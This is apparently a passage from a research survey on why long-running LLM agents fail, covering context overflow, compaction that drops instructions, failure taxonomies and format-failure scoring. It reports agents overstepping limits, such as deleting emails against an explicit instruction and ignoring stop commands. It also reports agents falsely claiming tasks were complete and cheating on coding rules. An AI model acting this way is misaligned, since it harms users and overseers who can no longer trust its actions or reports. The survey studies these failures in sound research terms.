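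Claude Opus 4.5's result is harder to interpret. At 96K, its runs averaged about 173,000 tokens, just inside its 200,000-token window, and its success rate had already dropped to 45.3%. At 256K, they averaged 1.84 million tokens, more than nine times the window. Zeng and colleagues attribute its many tool calls largely to truncation, because the agent had to fetch information again after the harness cut it. The 14.7% success rate at 256K therefore reflects both the long context and the lost text, which may have included the prompt itself.

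### Repairs that delete text and repairs that keep it out

Zeng and colleagues tested six fixes at 128K. Three delete text already in the context window: clearing old tool results, clearing old reasoning, and compaction. The other three give the agent new information or abilities. With context awareness, the agent sees how much room remains after each call. A memory tool lets it save notes in files and read them later. In programmatic tool calling, the agent writes a program that calls the tools, and only the program's final output enters the context.

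| Repair | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Clear tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Clear reasoning | 12.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Context awareness | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| Memory tool | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

With 75 runs per cell, one run changes a score by 1.3 percentage points. GPT-5.2's loss with compaction is two runs, which is too few to show that compaction did harm. Its gain with programmatic tool calling is eight runs, and the other two models also improved with that method.

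Clearing old tool results helps less than programmatic tool calling, partly because it happens late. The agent still reads every page of products and works with a long context until the context reaches the harness's threshold. The harness then deletes the oldest results, even if the agent still needs them, so the agent may have to repeat calls. GPT-5.2's trajectories grew from 141,000 to 181,000 tokens when the harness cleared tool results, but shrank to 102,000 with programmatic tool calling.

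A program saves space and also makes the search more systematic. If it loops through the catalogue until no pages are left, the agent cannot stop after the first 100 products by mistake. This probably accounts for some of the gain.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to deletion, because in many runs it may never have happened. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the harness deleted text only once the context passed 200,000 tokens, and their unrepaired runs averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, respectively.

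The effect of a repair also depends on how it is implemented. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers' version of programmatic tool calling and to 49.3% with Anthropic's. It fell to 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent harness, which includes compaction and can start subagents. In some of those runs, the model started many subagents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself in an even longer context.

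### Are longer runs simply harder tasks?

A shop with more products requires more correct decisions, even if the instructions stay the same. Difficulty clearly does not grow in proportion to size, though, perhaps because an agent can skip much of the added text. If a 256K task were equivalent to 32 independent 8K tasks, GPT-5.2 would pass less than 0.01% of the time, compared with its actual 21.3%. Claude Opus 4.5, which passed 96.0% of the 8K tasks, would pass about 27% of the time (0.96³²), so under this assumption the extra work alone could account for most of its fall.

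A better test keeps the environment the same and changes how much of it passes through the model's context. Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context as an Environment*, using Qwen3.8-Max on the two largest sizes of LOCA-bench. Their four agents all had the same model and tools.

| How the agent manages its context | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises its history | 86.7% | 65.3% |
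| Moves old text out and can recall it with a tool | 88.0% | 66.7% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Scroll: programmatic tool calling plus a searchable log of the whole run | 89.3% | 86.7% |

At 128K, the four agents scored within three points of each other. At 256K, the two that read tool results directly lost about 21 points, while the two that handled them in code lost 4.0 and 2.6. All four faced the same larger environments, so if size alone made the tasks harder, their losses should have been similar.

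A weaker form of the objection still holds, because code can make a large task easier as well as shorter. A loop over 200 products is no harder to write than one over 100, but a model that compares the products without code has twice as many chances to make a mistake. The experiment shows that much of the difficulty comes from passing large amounts of text through the model, but not how much of that difficulty is due to forgotten instructions.

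Using code also requires a model that can write it well. With Scroll, Qwen3.7-Max's score still fell from 78.7% to 60.0%, and Kimi K2.7 passed only about a third of the tasks at either size. Lin and colleagues found that weaker models made more execution errors or ended runs prematurely on tasks that combined many records.

*Context Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter design to separate the two effects. The input stream exceeds the agent's 32,768-token window at all but the lowest levels, but everything the agent must retain fits in half of the usable space. The questions require no search or inference, so failures come from how the agent managed its context.

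### Forgetting in longer and more complicated tasks

The other large study of long runs does not separate length from difficulty. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues built HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

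As subtasks were added, success fell slowly at first and then collapsed. The collapse came after very few additions in web tasks and much later in database tasks. If each added subtask had the same independent chance of failure, the largest drops would come at the beginning. A late collapse suggests that agents become less reliable per subtask as runs get longer, though the added subtasks may also interact in ways that make planning harder.

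HORIZON's failure categories include both mechanisms. In "catastrophic forgetting", the instruction is still in the context but the agent ignores it. For example, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments schema, and during a later cleanup the agent proposes dropping an index on the payments tables. In "memory limitation", the text is no longer in the context, as when earlier notices about who owns a file have been cut.

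These two categories and "false assumptions" together made up 27.5% of the failures. The rest were planning errors, misread instructions and other faults in carrying out the task. Forgetting therefore accounts for a minority of failures in HORIZON, although its share grows as tasks get longer. The language model that assigned the labels agreed well with a human annotator on 40 trajectories (a kappa of 0.84), but two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61), so the boundaries between categories are not sharp.

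*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu et al., June 2026) describes the same decline in 173 tasks with personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and email. Some tools return whole documents, and as this text accumulates, agents become worse at following the initial constraints and recalling what they have seen. Eventually they fail at even simple steps. The paper does not report how often this failure occurs.

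Its scores offer indirect support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, at 38.66%, but scored only 19.76% on tasks that involve managing content in a single application, where agents often have to navigate long documents. Those tasks may also be difficult for other reasons.

Describing only the tools from relevant applications in the prompt gave mixed results. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 29.25% to 46.23% when measured by the actions it carried out, but it barely changed on the benchmark's other measure, which grades intermediate steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on intermediate steps and slightly worse on the actions it carried out. Cutting irrelevant text from the prompt is easy, but it does not reliably help every model.

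### Instructions lost in compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running in the OpenClaw harness to suggest which emails to archive or delete, ending the request with "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails anyway and continued despite several commands to stop. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Yue's explanation that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

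This diagnosis is Yue's, and she was not certain of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but may have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also records the loss of the instruction as Yue's account. Compaction of the original request would not explain why the agent ignored the later commands to stop.

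In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In each of 100 sessions, the agent reviewed an inbox under a similar instruction until its context passed 100,000 tokens. The harness then compacted the context and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards.

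The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it did not (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Loss of the instruction is therefore a major cause of the deletions, but not the only one. In one session, the summary had also redescribed the task as deleting promotional emails, so the agent would receive any reminder alongside a conflicting description of the task. The "continue" message may also have contributed, because the agent received it only after compaction.

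In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into long conversations and checked whether they remained after compaction. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of them. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none. For one set of agent trajectories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens but averaged 11.6% at 100,000. The instructions were the same at both lengths, so a harder task cannot explain the difference.

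Most of the summarisers in that test were small open models. Stronger models lose less, but they still lose some kinds of instruction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (October 2026) had agents rebuild command-line programs without seeing the source code. The prompt contained three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The harness prompted each model to keep lasting constraints in its summaries.

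On average, the first compaction summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4's 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex's 2.73. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not cause them to start.

The loss hardly affected task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. Both scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, was more sensitive to early compaction. On a benchmark of reproducing research papers, it scored 0.38 with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more.

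Salle and colleagues argue that scores stay stable because the agent's code is still on the disk after compaction, so it can reread the files and work out what it was building. A ban on using the internet exists only in the conversation, so the agent can't recover it if the summary leaves it out. They found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions, where summaries lost 6.2% of the users' feature requirements but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The "vendor" rule is an instruction of this last kind.

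### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest protection is to store the rules separately and add them back after every compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages and copy any lasting instruction into a list, which the harness attached to each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The main compliance test was a question with two possible answers, so 54% is close to what guessing would score.

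Some harnesses already do this for rules in particular files. *What survives /compact in Claude Code*, a small test by rulestack, found that the main CLAUDE.md file came back after all eight compactions, but the text of a skill file loaded during the session was missing after two. A rule may therefore be more likely to survive compaction if the user puts it in the project's main instruction file instead of typing it into the chat.

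Saving the old conversation is not enough by itself. Salle and colleagues tested a harness that wrote the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper-reproduction tasks fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent has little reason to search the file for a rule it does not know it has lost, even though it can look up details it knows it needs.

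A maintained record can also help with fading, because it shows the model the requirements at every step. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the growing history with a record of the current state, the information the agent still needs and the work it still has to do. The agent updates the record after each action, and a checker looks for contradictions with the evidence. The method gave the best overall results on four benchmarks, including LOCA-bench, with all three models tested, and it continued to perform well as the context grew.

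As of late 2026, agents do not always lose their instructions. In a small test, *CTXAgent* (2026) reports perfect scores on standing rules and on recall of earlier facts in every condition, both in Claude Code and with an agent that managed its own context.

### Agents that know how much room is left

An agent can also change its behaviour because it expects to run out of context. In LOCA-bench, a running count of the remaining context made GPT-5.2 work longer. Its trajectories grew from 141,000 to 617,000 tokens, and its success rate improved slightly. With the same count, DeepSeek-V3.2's trajectories became shorter, and it passed three runs instead of eight. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have hurried to finish, as Anthropic reports Claude Sonnet 4.5 did near its context limit, but the scores alone do not establish this.

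In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. In one condition, the harness summarised the history when the context was 80% full. In the other, the model was shown how full its context was and could replace any part of the history with its own summary, then retrieve the original text later. The researchers set artificially small context limits to imitate the pressure of much longer tasks.

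With a context limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 21% of 90 questions about US federal finances when the harness managed the context, and 56% when the model did. The benefit of letting the model manage its own context shrank as the limit grew. It was also much smaller on a set of machine-learning tasks, which probably needed less context.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the same tools but edited its context in only 4% of tasks. At a limit of 64,000 tokens, it usually responded to the first warning by giving its answer, while the other models mostly made room and continued. A warning meant to prevent overflow can therefore cause a model to end a task early. At small limits, Opus 5.5 did worse editing its own context than when the harness summarised it.

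The wording of the prompt strongly affected when the models summarised their context. The researchers told them to consider summarising only when the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically first summarised at 29% of a 128,000-token limit instead of 84%, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 16%. Devoto and colleagues call this "context anxiety". At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the harness managed their context, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 showed no comparable change. A developer who shows an agent its remaining space should specify when to act on it and check whether the model frees space or stops working.

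## How often these failures occur and what they do to test scores

Most benchmarks record only whether a run passed, so a missing brace, an early stop and a wrong calculation all lower the score by the same amount. Researchers have to sort the failed runs into categories to find out how common each failure is. The resulting rates depend heavily on the categories they choose, and on whether the rates are percentages of all runs or only of the failed ones.

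### How six sets of categories line up

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a database, a card game and a shopping site, and sorted the runs by how they ended. A run could complete normally, overflow the context window, reach the turn limit, or end early because of an invalid format or an invalid action. A format is invalid if the output does not follow the layout set by the prompt, and an action is invalid if the output follows the layout but the action is not permitted.

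*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* instead sorts failures by what went wrong during the run. Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification of the system or task, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of results. A single run can show several modes.

Later schemes combine the two approaches. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a failure "explicit" if it can be linked directly to a specific breakdown, such as a malformed call, and "implicit" if the run ended normally but its result failed a check. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) separates runs that used up their budget from runs in which the agent wrongly declared the task complete, then subdivides each group by cause. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses six types of failure, and *WorldBench* uses five.

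The table gives the closest category in each scheme for seven kinds of failure. The matches are approximate because the definitions overlap.

| Failure | AgentBench | MAST | MCPMark | UniACE | DevicesWorld | WorldBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | Invalid format | Disobey task specification | Malformed tool call | Parsing failure | No recovery after an explicit error | Malformed loop |
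| Readable call with a wrong tool or argument | Invalid action | Disobey task specification | Malformed tool call | Tool invocation error | No recovery after an explicit error | Execution error |
| Action-less turn | Invalid format | Reasoning-action mismatch | Premature stop | Parsing failure | No recovery after an explicit error | Malformed loop |
| Early stop | Completed | Premature termination | Premature stop or abandoned | Reasoning deficit | Wrong declaration of completion | Wrong output |
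| False completion claim | Completed | Incorrect or incomplete verification | Implicit failure | Reasoning deficit | Wrong declaration of completion | Wrong output |
| Running out of steps | Task limit exceeded | Unaware of termination conditions | Turn limit exceeded | Iteration limit exceeded | Budget exhausted | Iteration-cap hit |
| Context overflow | Context limit exceeded | Loss of conversation history | Context window overflow | Context overflow | None | None |

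Early stopping is the hardest failure to trace across the schemes, because only MAST and MCPMark have a category for it. AgentBench counts a run as "completed" when the agent stops halfway and submits an answer. The nearest label in UniACE is "reasoning deficit", which covers any action that is valid in form but does not fit the goal. A low rate of early stopping in one of these studies may therefore reflect only the lack of a category for it.

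In MAST, unparseable output such as a missing brace falls under "disobey task specification", together with every other departure from the instructions, so that mode's share of failures is a poor measure of how often outputs fail to parse.

### Most failed runs end normally

MCPMark has 127 tasks that involve Notion, GitHub, a file system, a PostgreSQL database or a web browser. Each task starts from a prepared state, such as a code repository with a realistic history, and a script checks the final state. The agent loop has an implicit termination rule and a limit of 100 turns or one hour. Tasks take an average of 16.2 turns.

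For every model that Wu and colleagues analysed, most failures were runs that ended normally with a wrong result. These made up over 80% of failures for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and for Kimi K2, 66% for GPT-4.1 and 52% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the remaining failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly abandoned tasks or stopped prematurely, GPT-5 more often overflowed its context window, and Kimi K2 tended to repeat calls until it reached the turn limit. Malformed calls made up about 10% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures.

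An agent can end a task normally without having followed its prompt. If it skips one of five requirements and sends a confident closing message, MCPMark counts an implicit failure, just as it does for an arithmetic error. The 80% may therefore include failures to follow the prompt as well as failures of reasoning.

DevicesWorld tests agents on tasks that span phones, Linux computers and a simulated smart home, such as reading a code on one phone and entering it in a form on a computer. The best of five systems completed 12.5% of the tasks. In 58.3% of the failed runs, the agent declared the task complete when it was not. The most common fault in these runs was an output or device setting that existed but had the wrong content (45.1%). In another 25.7%, the agent had worked on all the relevant devices but left conditions unmet on at least two of them.

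GPT-5.5 failed 88% of its runs, and 75.0% of those failed runs ended with a false claim that the task was complete. That is about two-thirds of all its runs.

The same pattern was already visible in 2023, even though models were far weaker then. In AgentBench's operating-system tasks, 75.0% of runs completed normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%, so about 64% of all runs ended normally with a wrong result.

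### From shares of failures to shares of runs

The percentage of failures due to a given cause is hard to compare between models that fail at different rates. If malformed calls cause 10% of failures, they end 9% of runs for a model that fails nine times in ten, but only 1% for a model that fails once in ten.

If *s* is the share of runs that pass and *e* is the share of failures that are explicit breakdowns, then breakdowns end *e*(1 − *s*) of all runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 9.06% of its MCPMark runs, and 48% of its failures were explicit breakdowns. Breakdowns therefore ended 0.48 × 90.94%, or about 44%, of its runs. Malformed calls alone ended about 9% of them.

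Suppose that none of these runs had broken down, and that they had succeeded as often as the runs that ended normally. The score would then be

*s* / [1 − *e*(1 − *s*)],

which is 9.06 / 56.35, or about 16%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table applies the same calculation to two other models. Their figures are upper limits, because Wu and colleagues report only that more than 80% of these models' failures were implicit.

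| Model | Runs passed | Runs ended by a breakdown | Estimated score without breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 51.57% | under 9.7% | under 57.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.85% | under 15.6% | under 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.06% | 43.7% | 16.1% |

On this estimate, breakdowns lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 7 points, a large loss for a model that scored 9.1%. But they explain little of its 42.5-point gap with GPT-5, which would still be at least 35 points if neither model ever broke down. Repairing only the malformed calls would raise Gemini's score to about 10.5%.

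The assumption behind the 16% may well be wrong, because an agent is more likely to overflow its context or give up on hard tasks, which it might have failed anyway. Without any assumption, the score could be anywhere from 9%, if all the broken runs had failed for another reason, to 53%, if all of them had passed.

Wu and colleagues ran each task four times, which allows a rough check. If breakdowns were equally likely on every task, Gemini would have had a 56.3% chance of avoiding one on each attempt and a 10.1% chance of avoiding them on all four. Even if it always solved the same 16.1% of tasks when nothing broke, it would have passed only about 1.6% of tasks on all four attempts, or two out of 127. It actually passed five. These numbers are small, but they suggest that breakdowns were less common on the tasks Gemini could solve. In that case, its score without breakdowns would be lower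 than 16%.

### Runs with more than one failure

Calculations like this treat every failed run as having one cause. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, recorded every MAST failure mode in 310 runs of ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations work. The agents had to diagnose incidents in cloud systems by querying logs and metrics. Failed runs of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 failure modes, compared with 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Recording only one mode per run would have left out about 60% of the modes in Gemini's failed runs and about 80% in GPT-OSS-120B's.

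Agents often departed from the required tool format or order of steps and still found the cause of the incident. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps. Repeating a step can be sensible when an agent is checking whether a service has recovered.

Sebin and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones to identify which faults matter. Premature termination was a much stronger sign of failure for Kimi K2, with an increase of 46% in its failed runs. For Gemini 3 Flash, the clearest sign was incorrect verification, where the agent accepts a result without properly checking it. These are associations, and the comparison doesn't show that the faults caused the failures. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, but they also list it among the faults an agent can recover from.

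One fault can also cause another. Suppose the invented coding agent leaves a backslash out of its patch, repeats the faulty call until it runs out of steps, and never renames the setting. AgentBench could classify this run as "task limit exceeded". UniACE allows several labels, so the run could get both "parsing failure" and "iteration limit exceeded". Li and colleagues classify each run by its earliest major deviation, so they would trace this one to the error from which the agent did not recover. All three descriptions are accurate, but a developer would know to check the tool call only from the last two.

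Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied such chains in 2,518 trajectories from software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering and computer use, they classified 6,967 mistakes and marked each as a fresh error or a consequence of an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated steps, were the largest category, at 45.1% of mistakes. But only 35% of them were fresh errors, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. Counting visible errors would therefore overstate the importance of badly formed actions as a cause.

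One mistake also makes the next more likely. In software engineering, agents took a wrong step 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the chance of another error stays constant during a streak, the average streak lasts 1/(1 − 0.404), or 1.7 steps, in software engineering and 2.4 steps in computer use. Counting wrong steps would then overstate the number of separate problems by factors of about 1.7 and 2.4.

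Rahman and colleagues found no decisive first mistake in about 43% of failed runs, which went wrong gradually. A scheme that requires one cause per run would still have to assign a single cause to these runs.

Using several labels per run avoids that problem but makes the percentages harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues report each type's share of all labels, not of failed runs. Suppose a model fails 100 runs, all of them with a reasoning deficit and 50 also with a parsing failure. Parsing failures then make up 33% of the 150 labels, although they occurred in half of the failed runs. The 37.8% that UniACE gives for DeepSeek V3.2's parsing failures is a share of labels, so it cannot be used in the calculation for MCPMark.

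### How researchers label failures, and how reliable the labels are

The harness automatically records parse errors, full context windows and exhausted step limits, but a person or a language model has to read the trajectory to identify an early stop or a false claim. In the MAST study, trajectories averaged more than 15,000 lines.

Researchers usually measure agreement between two readers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

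κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters most for rare failures. If two readers each mark 10% of runs as malformed, they will agree on 82% of runs by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44.

When three annotators first applied the MAST categories to five trajectories, their agreement (kappa) was 0.24. They discussed their disagreements and rewrote, split and merged categories until kappa reached 0.88. This shows that trained people can apply the categories consistently, but an outside team might agree less often, because these annotators had helped write the definitions and the figure comes from only 15 trajectories. OpenAI's o1, used as a judge, agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77.

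Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed about equally well on whether a run contained a mistake (0.77) and on which step contained the first one (0.73). The type of mistake was harder to agree on. When two model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, classified mistakes that people had already located, their kappa was 0.66 for ten broad families and 0.30 for 88 specific categories. Rahman and colleagues sensibly draw their conclusions from the broad families. The two models agreed only moderately on whether a mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one (0.64), so the 35% and 69% above are also approximate.

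Judges do much worse when they have to find the mistake themselves. Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The highest accuracy at identifying the first mistake was 32.3% on failed computer-use runs and 26.8% on failed software runs. Accuracy fell as runs got longer. The skill seems to depend more on training than on size, because a 4-billion-parameter model that Rahman and colleagues trained on human labels beat the much larger judges.

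This weakness matters for any scheme that classifies a run by its earliest deviation, because a model that picks the wrong step may label a consequence as the cause.

A judge that agrees with people about whether agents succeeded may still label failures unreliably. In UniACE, Gemini 3 Flash's scores for agents' outputs agreed almost perfectly with people's (0.95, compared with 0.97 between two people). But whether an answer is right is a narrower question than why an agent got it wrong. The categories that the harness records are therefore the safest to compare between studies, while small differences in the share of early stops or reasoning faults may come from the judge.

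### Whether format failures shrink as models improve

In AgentBench's 2023 results, an invalid format ended 53.3% of runs in the database environment and 38.5% in the card game, across all models. The rate was zero in five of the other six environments. Every environment used the same models, so the difference came from the tasks and the harness. The database environment checked the format strictly and did not allow a retry, and the card game had unusually long instructions.

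*WorldBench*, a more recent comparison, tested nine models with the same prompts on 1,600 office tasks covering seven languages. The agent must write each action as a single JSON object and nothing else. If the harness finds no JSON in a response, it sends one reminder, and it counts a malformed action only if the second attempt also fails. A task counts as solved if the result passes every check and the agent has not changed any unrelated file.

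| Model | Malformed actions per task | Runs that reached the 30-step limit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 | 10% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.60 | 17% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 19% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 17% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.70 | 25% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.60 | 34% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.50 | 52% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.80 | 55% | 11.6% |
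| EuroLLM-9B | 5.10 | 58% | 10.8% |

The ranking of models by malformed actions is the exact reverse of their ranking by tasks solved. Weaker models produce more malformed actions partly because they take more steps, but their error rate per step is also higher. EuroLLM-9B could take at most 30 steps, so at least 17% of its actions were malformed. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 8.7 steps on the tasks it passed. If its other runs were no shorter, fewer than 5% of its actions were malformed.

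Stronger models therefore make fewer format errors in the same harness, but newer models do not always make fewer than older ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2026, wrote almost twice as many malformed actions as GPT-4o, from 2024. The harness may have contributed, since it limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and a model that reasons at length could run out before it finishes the JSON.

UniACE also found large differences between fairly recent models in a shared harness. Parsing failures made up 16.9% of the failure labels for Gemini 3 Flash and 37.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, where they were the most common type. Reasoning deficits were the most common type for GPT-5-mini (49.2%) and Qwen3-235B (71.6%). Calls to nonexistent tools or with invalid arguments still accounted for about 13% of the labels for each of these two models.

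DevicesWorld tests newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Failure to recover from an explicit error was the main problem in 20.5% of the runs that used up their budget, or about 8.5% of all failed runs. This category includes missing and invalid actions but also timeouts in the test software, so badly formed output was the main cause of a smaller share of failures, though it may have been a minor problem in others.

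None of these studies follows one model family through several releases in an unchanged harness, which would be the clearest test. Even then, a failure type's share of all failures would not show whether it had become less common. If a new model fails half as often for every reason, malformed calls become half as common but still make up the same share of failures.

### Whether a format failure should count against the model

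Benchmarks normally score an unparseable answer as a failure, even if the model solved the problem. This is right for a user who runs the agent in that harness, because a customer gets no refund if the agent works it out correctly but then makes a broken tool call. Leaving such runs out of the score would hide a real fault and favour models that break down on the hardest tasks.

The objection is that the score then reflects how well the model suits one particular parser. The best evidence for this comes from UniACE, in which Zhu and colleagues moved seven benchmarks into a common harness with structured tool calls but kept their tasks and success criteria. In AgentBench's database tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Judging by the traces, most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain came from fewer parsing failures. The gap between the two models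 shrank from 23.7 points to 7.8, so the original test had made Llama 2 look much worse at database work than it was.

Changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o had scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 20.0%. In the common harness, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 55.7%. Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4o's longer responses sometimes delayed its tool calls or did not match the required format.

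However, DeepSeek V3.2's scores on three sets of τ²-bench tasks fell by 23.8, 35.5 and 11.1 points with the common harness. DeepSeek also had the largest share of parsing failures in UniACE, so the common format may have suited it badly. These comparisons change the prompts, memory and error handling along with the call format, and no experiment isolates the effect of each.

The termination rule can matter as much as the parser. In one web-search task from BFCL, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the current headmistress of a football coach's old school. The original harness's prompt included an instruction to reply "I do not know" if the model had no answer, and the harness accepted any plain-text reply as final. The agent identified the coach but gave up after three of its 20 steps. In the common harness, the agent could finish only by calling a tool named *final_answer*, and it found the headmistress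 in five steps. This is a single task, but the original score would have counted the agent's early stop as a lack of knowledge.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one score for two purposes. A company choosing a model for its existing product needs a score that includes format failures, because its customers will experience them. A researcher studying what the model can do needs to know whether a retry or another call format would have made the run succeed. Both can use the same test if it reports the ordinary score, the share of runs that ended in a format failure, and the score after a fixed number of retries. A second score can take little extra work. Chen and colleagues rescored function calls that had the wrong field names, which requires no new runs if the model's intended call is clear. The rescored result should not replace the ordinary score, because a rescored call never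 ran and might have failed at a later step.

The second score is especially important in safety tests, where a format failure can make a model look safer than it is. An agent that attempts something harmful but writes a broken tool call does no harm, so the test may record safe behaviour. Zhu and colleagues also used their common harness to run Agent-SafetyBench, which tests whether agents act safely. The share of safe interactions fell by 10.2 points for Llama 3.1 70B, to 21.0%, and by 14.4 points for Qwen2.5 72B, to 22.9%. After reading some of the runs, they suggest that the harness executed more of the agents' actions, including unsafe ones that parsing failures had previously blocked. If that is right, developers who fix an agent's tool calls should repeat its safety tests.
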